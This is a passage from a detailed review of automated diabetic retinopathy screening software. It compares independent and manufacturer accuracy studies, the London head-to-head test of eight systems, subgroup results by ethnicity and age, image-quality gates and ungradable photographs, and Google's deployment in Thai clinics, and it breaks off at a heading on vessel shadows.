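A product's measured accuracy can be very different when an outside team tests it. Eyenuk, the maker of EyeArt, led the team behind *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019). The team ran the software on photographs from 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 primary care clinics and measured a sensitivity and specificity for referable DR of about 91% each. Heydon, Egan and colleagues (2021) had no commercial partner for *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*. They ran a slightly later version on photographs from 30,405 consecutive visits to three English screening programmes and measured a sensitivity of 95.7% but a specificity of only 54%.

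Heydon and colleagues attributed the difference to the operating threshold, the cameras, photograph quality and the human grading. In the English test, EyeArt reported any sign of DR, so it flagged 89% of people whose DR was too mild to refer. These flags counted as false alarms.

EyeArt's sensitivity also depends on how ungradable photographs are counted. Heydon and colleagues classed photographs as needing referral if human graders could not grade them. By that definition, EyeArt wrongly passed 95 visits, 78 of which had ungradable photographs. Excluding ungradable photographs would raise its sensitivity to 98.8%. EyeArt flagged all 172 visits with proliferative DR and all 290 with moderate-to-severe DR.

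### How to set up a fair comparison

The UK National Screening Committee advises the country's governments on screening. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025) set out its thinking on automated retinal imaging software in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*. They give several reasons why manufacturers' studies can report better results than independent ones. A company may pick photographs because they are cheap or quick to obtain, and may leave out poor-quality ones. In an independent test, outsiders choose the photographs, run the software and analyse the results. The photographs must also be new to the manufacturer, because a neural network can learn quirks of its training images that do not hold in other images.

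Testing on consecutive patients means including everyone who came for screening in a given period, so cataracts, blurred photographs and borderline cases stay in the sample. An enriched sample, like those in some of the pivotal trials, distorts estimates of false alarms and workload. Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024), for instance, tested the algorithms in *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* on 106 consecutive patients and 50 more from a hospital.

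Running every product on the same photographs also makes the results easier to compare. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) describes a test of two products on 1,716 patients. IDx-DR could analyse the photographs of 66.7% of them, and RetCAD could analyse those of 94.3%. If each manufacturer had published accuracy only for the patients its software could analyse, the two accuracy figures would have described different groups of people.

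The software must be locked, so the company hands over a finished version and cannot adjust it after seeing the results. The researchers should also choose which subgroups to compare in advance. Among a dozen comparisons by age, sex and ethnicity, one or two may show a difference by chance, and a team that chooses afterwards can report whichever it likes.

Finally, the test has to be large, because serious disease is rare in screening. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports a sensitivity of 100% for referable DR among 1,051 consecutive patients. Only 25 of them had referable DR, so the confidence interval extends down to 86.3%, and none had severe disease. Small studies can also make a product look worse than it is. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 89.7%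 in Oslo for the EyeArt version that Heydon and colleagues had tested. That percentage fits 26 of 29 eyes, a sample too small to rule out the 95.7% measured in England.

Pooling studies gives a larger sample but does not solve the problem of comparing products. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined 82 studies of 25 regulator-approved products, covering 887,244 examinations in 28 countries. The products had different thresholds and definitions of disease, so a clinic can learn little from their average accuracy about the one it is thinking of buying. Retinal Physician interprets the estimates as a sign that the products are accurate overall, but still recommends testing each one in the population that will use it.

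### Eight systems on the same London photographs

The largest head-to-head test comes from the screening programme in North East London. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, invited 25 companies whose products had, or might soon have, a CE mark, and eight took part. The researchers used about 1.2 million photographs, taken from everyone screened in 2021 and 2022. After they removed visits with incomplete grading, 201,438 visits by 126,365 people remained.

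The companies had 15 months to submit software that would run on the researchers' secure server. No company had used these photographs for training, and the researchers stored the human grades where the software could not access them. The reference standard was the programme's final grade for the worse eye, after up to three graders had looked at the photographs. Graders based this grade on the same two-field photographs that the software analysed, unlike the reading-centre standard in the American pivotal trials.

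The researchers tested the software as a filter ahead of human graders, so a positive result meant any DR, an image the software could not assess, or a technical failure. "Referable" in the table covers proliferative DR, moderate-to-severe DR and maculopathy (the English programme's term for diabetic damage at the macula). The two sensitivity columns exclude photographs that human graders could not grade.

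| System | Sensitivity, proliferative DR | Sensitivity, all referable DR | False positives among people with no DR | Share of all visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.5% | 98.7% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 99.4% | 98.2% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| DRISTi | 98.7% | 87.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Retmarker | 97.7% | 83.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |
| Eyecheckup | 97.5% | 95.8% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| Remidio | 97.1% | 87.0% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
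| MONA | 96.8% | 84.2% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| OphtAI | 95.8% | 89.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |

Of the 1,978 visits with proliferative DR, NEC missed about 10 (99.5% sensitivity), EyeArt about 12, and OphtAI about 83 (95.8% sensitivity). About 62 of OphtAI's misses were among the 826 visits in which the graders had seen no maculopathy. An older version of EyeArt had flagged all 172 proliferative cases in the study by Heydon and colleagues. The two EyeArt results are compatible, since software that misses 0.6% of cases has roughly a one-in-three chance of missing none in 172.

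Three of the eight systems, NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi, detected proliferative disease slightly more often than the programme's primary graders, who look at each set of photographs first. The other five detected it less often, with a clear gap for OphtAI and MONA. This comparison counts any report of DR as a detection, because the software only had to report DR of some kind and because photographs with any DR go to a second grader in this programme. Primary graders reported DR in 98.4% of proliferative cases and called the disease referable in 95.8%. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did as well as or better than primary graders at detecting moderate or worse DR, which is true for proliferative disease if the systems are compared with the 95.8% figure. The 98.4% figure favours the graders, because a second grader checks only one in ten of the sets in which a primary grader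 sees no DR, so some of the primary graders' misses are never found.

The same practice affects the false positives. If the software found a microaneurysm that a primary grader had missed and nobody rechecked the image, the software's answer counted as wrong.

Some systems produced fewer false positives than others without missing more referable disease. EyeArt flagged fewer people without DR than DRISTi did and also detected more referable disease. Remidio matched DRISTi's sensitivity for referable disease with less than a quarter of its false positives among people with no DR. Six of the eight systems had a second approved threshold, which produced fewer false positives but detected less disease. A buyer can therefore adjust the balance somewhat, but no threshold adjustment would make these products equivalent.

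The systems differed most on the mildest referable disease, mild DR with maculopathy, where sensitivity ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%. This group made up 18,620 of the 24,479 referable visits. Human graders also often disagree about these cases.

England requires its human graders to detect more than 85% of referable DR. Retmarker and MONA fell just short of this. There is no separate requirement for proliferative disease, and Rudnicka and colleagues propose also judging software on the lower confidence limit for each severe grade. *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*, a Digital Health article from the same research team, gives the software's accuracy for sight-threatening disease as 96–99%. Those figures match the sensitivities for moderate-to-severe and proliferative DR. The screening committee's paper also counts maculopathy as sight-threatening, which widens the range to 84–99%.

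Rudnicka and colleagues checked what the programme had done with patients who had referable DR and good eyesight, across 18,887 visits. Each system missed between 5 and 24 patients whom the programme had referred urgently for DR, and between 6 and 56 whom it had referred to hospital less urgently. Most of the other patients the software missed had gone for repeat imaging within six months. These counts are lower than those for missed proliferative cases, probably because they leave out patients with poor eyesight and because the proliferative grade includes disease that treatment has already stabilised.

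### How much grading would remain

The English programme screened about 2.2 million people in the year to March 2018. If a system flagged 23% of them, human graders would see 506,000 people and the software would clear almost 1.7 million. If it flagged 74%, graders would see 1,628,000 and the software would clear only 572,000. If graders also checked a tenth of the software's negative results, as they now do with those of primary graders, they would have about 169,000 more checks in the first case and 57,000 more in the second.

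The system at 23%, which Retinal Physician describes as the best-performing, is best only on workload. That system, MONA, missed about 3,900 of the 24,479 referable visits in London, while NEC, at the other end of the range, missed about 300. EyeArt offers a better trade-off than NEC because it missed only about 120 more referable visits while flagging 50,000 fewer visits overall. A programme that chose NEC over EyeArt would have its graders look at roughly 400 more sets of photographs for each additional referable case.

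These national totals assume that England has the same mix of disease as North East London in 2021 and 2022, where 12.2% of visits involved referable DR. The figure was 4.8% in the three programmes that Heydon and colleagues studied several years earlier. If the London detection rates held for that milder mix, MONA would flag about 18% of visits and NEC about 72%, so the spread between products would remain as wide.

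The number of people screened has also changed since 2018. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare* puts it at more than three million across England and Wales, each screened every one or two years. Rudnicka and colleagues cite possible savings of £8–10 million a year, but that estimate is based on earlier software, and they call for a new one.

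### An earlier test on American veterans

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) reached a much less favourable conclusion than the similar London study did four years later. It used 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans screened at government hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. Of 23 companies invited, five took part and supplied seven algorithms, each locked on a workstation with no internet connection. Sensitivity ranged from 50.98% to 85.90% and specificity from 60.42% to 83.69%.

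Specialists then regraded the photographs from 735 visits without seeing the original grades. Against this stricter standard, the hospitals' graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. Two algorithms were more sensitive than the graders but less specific, and only one matched them on both measures. Among gradable photographs, the graders had missed no case of moderate or worse DR. One algorithm missed 25.58% of proliferative disease. That percentage and the published P value are both consistent with 11 misses in 43 cases, so the algorithm's true miss rate could be between about 15% and 40%. Even a 15% miss rate would be dangerous in a tool used alone to decide who needs an eye examination.

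Much of the gap between the headline figures from London and the veterans' study comes from how each defined disease. The veterans' programme refers people with any DR, even a single microaneurysm, and Lee and colleagues also counted ungradable photographs as positive. Rudnicka and colleagues' main figures cover only referable DR. Applying the veterans' definition to their published counts for the London visits gives sensitivities from about 58% for MONA to 96% for NEC across the eight systems, a range only modestly better than the veterans' 51–86%.

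The photographs were also worse. Graders could not grade 2.5% of visits in Atlanta, which routinely used drops to widen the pupil, compared with 16.2% in Seattle, which did not. In London, where drops are standard, the figure was about 2.8%. The algorithms did better overall in Atlanta, although staff there also had more training in photography and retook poor pictures. In the veterans' files, fewer than half of the photographs from an average visit showed the retina at all. Lee and colleagues had told the companies about the cameras and file formats beforehand and let them adapt their software.

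None of this readily explains the missed proliferative disease. Those photographs were gradable, the disease was severe, and the human graders had found every case. Most likely, the algorithm was weak overall or performed poorly on the veterans' photographs. Nobody outside the study can tell which product it was, because Lee and colleagues promised the companies anonymity to recruit them. Eyenuk, Retmarker and the makers of OphtAI took part in both studies, so results by name would have shown whether their software improved between the two.

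Rudnicka and colleagues published every result by name, but 17 of the 25 companies they approached did not take part. They suggest that some may not have taken part because they feared a poor result. If so, the range of results across the whole market could be wider than the table shows.

### Ethnic groups and retinal pigment

The colour of a healthy retina depends partly on its pigment. A network trained mainly on pale retinas may do worse on darker ones, much as pulse oximeters (finger clips that measure blood oxygen) are less accurate on darker skin. This is a reasonable worry given the available training data. According to Retinal Physician, fewer than 20% of public retinal datasets include patient demographics, and no representative images exist for nearly half of the world's population.

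North East London is a good place to compare results between ethnic groups, because 39% of the visits were by South Asian patients, 32% by White patients and 17% by Black patients. The study's hardest task was to measure sensitivity for proliferative DR about equally precisely in all three groups, so the researchers based its size on that. They calculated that they needed 200,000 visits for the lower confidence limits to differ by no more than one percentage point, assuming a sensitivity of at least 90%. For moderate-to-severe and proliferative DR, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between subgroups. Rudnicka and colleagues report no systematic bias by ethnicity, sex or deprivation for these grades.

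Some of the gaps were larger for referable DR as a whole. In this table, a false alarm is a positive result in someone without referable DR, even if they have mild DR.

| System | Sensitivity, White patients | Sensitivity, Black patients | False alarms, White patients | False alarms, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 54.4% | 37.8% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 32.5% | 23.6% |
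| Eyecheckup | 96.4% | 94.2% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 70.5% | 69.3% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 10.0% | 16.3% |

DRISTi missed more referable disease in Black patients than in White patients but raised fewer false alarms, as if its threshold were higher for Black patients. EyeArt and MONA showed the opposite pattern. A manufacturer might correct these shifts by recalibrating the scores. OphtAI and Remidio had both lower sensitivity and more false alarms in Black patients, which suggests that they had more trouble telling disease from its absence. Sensitivity alone would not distinguish OphtAI's problem from DRISTi's.

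Even these comparisons can mislead, because software that reports any DR will raise more "false alarms" in a group with more mild DR, and the groups may differ in age. Age made a larger difference than ethnicity for several systems. MONA detected 90.2% of referable DR in patients under 30 but 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. DRISTi's false-alarm rate rose from 25.4% in patients aged 30 to 44 to 66.4% in the oldest group. Cataracts and small pupils probably explain much of this, and the human graders also missed more disease in older patients.

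Ethnic categories only roughly indicate what the camera records. Retinal Physician describes an alternative, the retinal pigment score, which software computes from the photograph on a continuous scale. Researchers validated it in two large British health studies, and a genetic analysis linked it to 20 regions of the genome associated with skin and hair colour. Average scores differ between ethnic groups, but the ranges overlap a great deal.

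That overlap is the main argument against relying on group averages. Suppose a system detects 98% of disease in most retinas but only 80% in the darkest. Its average sensitivity would be 97.1% in a group where 5% of people have the darkest retinas, and 92.6% in a group where 30% do. These averages differ by less than five points, but in both groups sensitivity is 18 points lower for the darkest retinas than for the rest. Analysing the results by pigment score would show that gap directly.

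Results by ethnicity are still worth reporting. Screening programmes already record ethnicity, and a health service has to know whether it is missing more disease in one community than in another, whatever the cause. Pigment is only one possible cause, because DR progresses at different rates in different ethnic groups, and the mix of lesions, the quality of the photographs and the human reference grades may also differ. A system could therefore perform equally well across the pigment scale and still perform worse for one ethnic group. A test as large as the London one could include both analyses. Rudnicka and colleagues reported results by ethnicity but not by pigment.

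### What the National Screening Committee asks for

The committee has been considering this software for England since a proposal in 2019. An evidence review it commissioned concluded in 2021 that certain systems were safe and better value than manual grading, but that social and ethical questions needed more work. The review found good-quality British studies of only three systems: EyeArt 2.1, RetmarkerSR and iGradingM.

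The committee judges screening programmes against 20 criteria. Since diabetic eye screening already exists, Macdonald and colleagues concentrate on the seven that new software could affect, which concern accuracy, clinical impact, social and ethical acceptability, cost-effectiveness and implementation. They ask manufacturers and researchers to report results for each grade of disease, with confidence intervals, because mistaking proliferative DR for a healthy retina does far more harm than mistaking a healthy retina for mild DR. They do not set a minimum sensitivity.

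Macdonald and colleagues outline a sequence of studies that could support adoption. The first is a large test on stored photographs, preferably of several products at once and with enough patients from each main ethnic group. The software then runs alongside the live service without affecting anyone's care, which can reveal technical problems that would not appear on a research server. In the last stage, programmes act on the software's results and compare screening with and without it, for example by randomly assigning sites to one or the other.

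Only that last stage can measure the accuracy of the whole service. Human graders can overturn a false alarm, so the committee worries less about low specificity in software that only filters photographs. But graders who know that the software has flagged an image may be more inclined to see disease in it. If so, more healthy people would be sent to hospital clinics, which a test of the software alone would not predict. The committee also wants evidence about sight as well as detection. Trials that follow patients until they lose vision would be slow and very large, so it accepts models that estimate the effect on sight from known rates of progression.

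The London study meets the requirement for a large comparison on stored photographs, and Heydon and colleagues ran EyeArt in parallel with routine care. There is much less evidence from programmes that act on the software's results. According to Retinal Physician in 2026, most commercial systems still lacked prospective implementation studies. Of the established nationwide and regional programmes it listed in Europe, it named only Scotland's, which began automated triage in 2011, as having adopted the technology.

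## Failures at the point of care: unreadable images, unsuitable patients and diseases the software does not look for

Tests on stored photographs leave out the step of taking the picture. In a clinic, small pupils, a cataract, a room that is too bright or a slow internet connection may prevent the software from returning a result. A correct result for diabetic retinopathy can still mislead if the patient has a different eye disease, and accuracy figures may not hold for patients or cameras outside the manufacturer's trials.

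### From the camera to a referral without a result

With IDx-DR, the operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A program on the clinic's computer sends them to the manufacturer's server, which checks their quality before returning a result for DR. If the quality is too low, the operator receives advice on how to improve the photographs and retakes them, using drops to widen the patient's pupils if necessary. If the software still cannot produce a result, the clinic must refer the patient to an eye care provider. According to the label, such a patient may have sight-threatening DR or a cataract.

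According to Innolitics' copy of the FDA summary, about 65% of participants in the pivotal trial completed the photographs at the first attempt, 12% completed them after one or two retries, and 23.6% needed three or more retries. Drops to widen the pupils were also needed for 23.6%, which suggests that operators used them after three failed attempts. If so, most of those patients had usable photographs at the first attempt with drops. The software gave a result for about 96% of participants.

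Routine clinics may need dilating drops more often. Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025) describe an American primary care study of IDx-DR in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*. In that study, only 55% of the readable photographs came from undilated pupils. They also cite a hospital in Taiwan where a trained technician took every photograph in a dark room, yet only 981 of 1,432 (69%) were good enough to analyse.

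The operator's skill also affects whether images are usable. In a Temple University study that MDedge reported in 2024, photographs from nine primary care clinics were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. The study's leader noted that the eye clinics had a trained photographer. Operator training in the studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed lasted from one hour to two weeks. One clinic hung fabric around the camera to block stray light.

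Pupil-dilating drops make unreadable images much less common. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, doctors photographed 700 people with a handheld camera before and after dilation. The share with at least one eye that either grader could not read fell from 31.0% to 11.4%, and the share with both eyes unreadable to both graders fell from 12.0% to 1.1%. But drops take time to work and blur the patient's vision for a few hours. Some places also restrict who may give them, which is why field workers in low- and middle-income countries often don't use them, according to *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*. Drops also help little when a dense cataract blocks the view. In the 700-person study, specialists could not assess 40 eyes even at the reference examination, and 37 of those had advanced clouding of the lens.

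### How a quality gate works

A quality gate is the step that decides whether a photograph is good enough to grade. It may measure sharpness, brightness and the position of the macula, or it may be a second classifier trained on photographs labelled readable or unreadable. Either way, it gives each photograph a score, and the software rejects those below a threshold.

A strict image-quality check rejects some photographs that a specialist could have graded, and the patient then needs a retake, pupil-dilating drops or a trip to another clinic. If the check is more lenient, it accepts photographs in which blur or darkness may hide the small red dots of early disease, so the software can report no diabetic retinopathy from an image too poor to show it. *Automated Identification of Different Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of a handheld camera, attributes some of its false negatives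 and false positives to slight losses of image quality. This explanation is plausible but untested, because it comes from looking back at the misclassified photographs.

Products differ widely in the image quality they require. In the comparison described earlier, RetCAD could analyse photographs from far more of the same patients than IDx-DR could. IDx-DR may have rejected many usable photographs, or RetCAD may have graded some that were too poor to trust. The only way to tell is to have experts examine the patients whom one product accepted and the other rejected.

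Experts do not fully agree on which images are readable. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, one grader classed 105 images as ungradable, but two other graders both considered 30 of them gradable. An image-quality filter trained on one person's labels will reproduce that person's standard.

A photograph that is too poor to rule out disease can also still show it. If half the retina is dark and the other half has large haemorrhages, the patient needs a specialist. If the software's quality check rejects the whole photograph, the patient is still referred, but the clinic does not learn that the referral is urgent. A manufacturer could avoid this by letting the software report any disease it finds and applying the quality check only to negative results. Shadows in a scan that passes the check can still cause errors.

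### Google's deployment in Thailand

The best-known account of these problems comes from Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. Nurses sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) explains some of the delay: nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches that covered several weeks, and the ophthalmologist then took another week or two to reply. Google's classifier could in principle give an answer in under ten minutes.

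Emma Beede, a user experience researcher at Google, and her colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review. Patients without a result had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean lost wages and a long journey. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

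Slow connections caused further delays because the software ran on a remote server. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in its first two hours. A fundus photograph can take up 5 to 20 megabytes, according to *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026). Uploading four 10-megabyte photographs at one megabit per second would take more than five minutes.

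Some nurses still valued the software because they could tell during the visit whether a patient needed referral, and some hoped the result would persuade doctors who dismissed their judgement. Beede told MIT Technology Review of one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

Okolo (2020) argues in *AI in the "Real World"* that involving nurses and patients before deployment would have prevented many of the problems, but notes that Google's researchers had done fieldwork before the software arrived. Fieldwork alone was evidently not enough, and a trial run with the clinics' own cameras, rooms and internet connections might have revealed more.

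*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team changed its protocol during the study. Instead of automatically referring everyone with an ungradable photograph, it had eye specialists review the photograph together with the patient's records. Figures from Tran and colleagues suggest how many journeys such a review could save. In the Thai accuracy trial, retina specialists agreed that referral was necessary for only 387 of 602 images (64%) that the software had referred as ungradable. A separate expert panel agreed for 236 of 409 (58%). In the specialists' opinion, then, roughly four in ten of these referrals were unnecessary. But the review takes up specialists' time, and the software was introduced because specialists were scarce. The patient may also no longer get an answer on the day.

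In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) measured the system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software's sensitivity for vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who also read each image. Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4% for the software and 95.5% for the regional specialists. A panel of retina specialists provided the reference standard.

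These results show that the classifier could work well on photographs from ordinary Thai clinics. An earlier test, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), had used 25,326 stored Thai images, all gradable. The later trial was more realistic, but it still excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, those already diagnosed with severe DR or macular oedema, and those with another eye disease that needed referral. Specialists also read every image as a safety measure, so the trial did not test the classifier without specialist review. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the trial.

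The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for DR, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor eyesight. In *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues (2023) list a second pair of accuracy figures from the trial, a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 89.3%, with moderate DR and ungradable images counted as referable. The lower specificity cannot be attributed to the ungradable images alone, because the disease cut-off also changed.

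Retinal Physician reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in Thailand and attributes this range to Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues. The figure is separate from the "more than a fifth" in Beede and colleagues' fieldwork. The range does not appear in the abstract of the 2022 trial, and Retinal Physician does not explain why the rate varies so much. Differences between clinics could explain the variation, but the attribution needs checking before anyone uses the range to plan a service.

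Google later published its lessons in Widner, Virmani and colleagues' *Lessons learned from translating AI from development to deployment in healthcare*. In its summary, *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, the company reports that the tool had by then screened more than 200,000 patients in several countries. Google recommends training on images of the same quality as those taken in real clinics, and warns that the software may force a clinic to change how it schedules and informs patients. This is useful advice from people who ran the system, but the summary includes no before-and-after figures showing how much these changes helped.

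Yuan and Lee (2022) were more sceptical. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, they wrote that slow connections and camera problems had no validated solutions, and that benefits such as better attendance at specialist appointments were implied but unproven.

Running the software on a device in the clinic avoids uploading photographs. Tran and colleagues cite an Australian study that used an offline system in hospital diabetes clinics and Aboriginal medical services, with good accuracy and acceptance by staff. The 2026 edge-cloud design reduces uploads by screening photographs with a small model on the local computer and sending only those likely to show disease to a larger model for grading. Its developers tested it on a public collection of stored photographs, so its savings in data and time are estimates.

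### Counting people without a result

Studies differ in how they count patients whose images the software cannot read, and this choice can change the reported accuracy more than a new version of the software would. The effect can be calculated for the IDx-DR trial, because the reading centre had graded 38 people whose images the software rejected for insufficient quality, ten of whom had more than mild DR.

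Adding these 38 to the 819 people in the published analysis gives 208 with the disease and 649 without.

- **Excluded:** sensitivity is 173/198 and specificity is 556/621, as in the published results.
- **Counted as positive:** the ten people with the disease become true positives and the other 28 become false positives. Sensitivity is 183/208 and specificity is 556/649.
- **Counted as negative:** the ten become missed cases and the 28 become true negatives. Sensitivity is 173/208 and specificity is 584/649.

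The differences are modest because few people had unreadable images. The right-hand columns of the table show a hypothetical clinic that screens 1,000 people and gets no result for 200 of them. In this example, the software is as accurate as in the trial when it gives a result, and 24% of people have the disease, whether or not their images are readable.

| People without a result | Sensitivity, trial | Specificity, trial | Sensitivity, 20% unreadable | Specificity, 20% unreadable |
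|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 87.4% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| Counted as positive | 88.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 71.6% |
| Counted as negative | 83.2% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 91.6% |

Excluding patients with unreadable images shows how accurate the software is when it gives a result, but not how often it gives none. Counting these patients as positive reflects a clinic that refers them all, but it can make weak software look sensitive. A program that rejected every photograph would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Counting them as negative reflects a clinic that sends them home without a result or follow-up. A clinic therefore needs to know the software's imageability (the proportion of patients who get a result) as well as its accuracy, and what staff will do with patients who get no result.

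Some studies, including the Thai trial's analysis of referable disease, also treat an ungradable image as a reason for referral in the reference standard. The software is then counted as correct when it rejects a photograph that the experts could not read either. That is reasonable for a referral decision, but it does not mean the software has detected DR.

Many studies leave out patients whose images cannot be graded. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies had excluded ungradable images from their results. Even *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022), which tested software on photographs from routine practice at a Spanish hospital, used only gradable ones. The handheld-camera study *Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic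 Retinopathy* (2019) analysed 5,752 of its 6,404 patients after excluding those with ungradable or unlabelled images.

Unreadable images would matter less if the patients concerned had the same risk as everyone else. In the IDx-DR trial, 26% of these patients had more than mild DR, close to the 24% among those with a result, but there were only 38 of them, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 42%. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed a larger group of 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no DR, 10.0% had some DR and 28.4% were ungradable again. The share with DR at that second visit could therefore have been between 10% and 38%, depending on how many of those who were ungradable again had it.

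Scotland's programme examines people with unsatisfactory photographs using a slit lamp, a microscope with a bright, narrow beam. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* also supports referring these people, because cataract often makes photographs ungradable in Vietnam and a patient with a dense cataract needs an eye clinic whether or not they have DR. Referral helps only those who attend, and the review of follow-up appointments found too little data on ungradable images to estimate how many people drop out of screening.

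### Diseases outside the software's task

A negative result from a DR classifier means only that the software did not find DR at or above its cut-off. The IDx-DR label warns specifically about glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve and may be more common in people with diabetes. Patients could easily think a negative result rules out glaucoma too, because the operator photographs the optic disc, where glaucoma leaves visible signs. A human grader might notice a suspicious disc while looking for DR, but an autonomous tool gives its result without anyone examining the images.

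How often this leads to harm is unknown. The reading centre in the IDx-DR trial graded DR and macular oedema, so the trial cannot show how many people with negative results had another disease. The Thai trial excluded people who had another eye disease that needed referral. According to Cleland and colleagues, a team studying a system called DAPHNE tested how well it detected other diseases, but had too few cases to report sensitivity or specificity.

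In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, if the software gives 820 a negative result and 2% of those 820 have undetected glaucoma, about 16 people leave with an untreated disease. Because the software does not look for glaucoma, these cases do not count as errors, and its published miss rate would include none of them.

The FDA says patients should continue to have their usual eye examinations, but many of the people primary care screening is meant to reach do not have them. As a further safeguard, the Thai clinics referred patients with poor eyesight. An eye chart can reveal the effect of a cataract or advanced macular disease when the DR result is negative. It is much less useful for glaucoma, which usually spares central vision until late in the disease.

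Another option is to look for more diseases in the same photograph. Researchers have tested the SELENA+ system on possible glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration as well as DR. But each disease needs its own validation, and checking for more diseases produces more false alarms. If three classifiers each had a specificity of 95% and made independent errors, a person with none of the diseases would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

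### Patients and cameras outside the tests

Some people who come for screening are outside the group a product is authorised for. Eyenuk, for example, had to remove people with a recorded history of DR from its EyeArt trial. Someone with known DR needs follow-up of that disease, and someone with new floaters or blurred vision needs an examination whatever the software reports. A negative screening result could delay either, but this risk remains hypothetical because the pivotal trials did not measure it.

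FDA's summary states that IDx used no existing clinical data to support use in children. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial of autonomous screening in young people with diabetes, in which 100% of those offered it completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye care provider. This is strong evidence that screening on the spot solves the problem of missed appointments. However, a completed examination can still give a wrong result, so accuracy in young people needs separate evidence.

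The simplest way to identify unsuitable patients is to ask them, before the photograph, about their age, symptoms, earlier diagnoses and eye surgery. This depends on patients knowing the answers and staff having time to ask, and a paper record in another clinic may not be available. The questions would be harder to skip if the software did not run until staff entered the answers, though this could not correct a wrong answer.

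Photographs from an unapproved camera are harder to notice, because they may be sharp and pass the quality check. Their colours, contrast or field of view may still differ from those of the images the manufacturer used to test the software, as they did with LumineticsGo. The IDx-DR label also excludes black-and-white photographs and scans of printed photographs.

Changing the camera can affect the proportion of images that are gradable, as well as accuracy. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a fall of about 20% in this proportion when staff use handheld cameras without dilating the pupils. By contrast, AEYE Health reported that over 99% of patients received a result from AEYE-DS with the handheld Optomed Aurora, according to Eyewire. That figure comes from the company's own trials of one combination of camera and software.

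Clinics can avoid most of this risk by buying the camera and software as an authorised pair. If a clinic wants to use a different camera, it can photograph the same patients with both cameras, compare the results and have an expert grade the photographs where they differ. A few dozen patients would be enough to reveal a large rise in rejected images, but too few of them would have severe DR to show whether the software misses more cases with that camera.

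## How vessel shadows and noise produce false findings

A scan can pass a quality check and still contain dark patches, bright spots or traces of flow that no disease caused. Software may then report fluid, bleeding or missing blood flow in healthy tissue, or fail to detect disease that these artefacts hide.

### Why a shadow looks like disease

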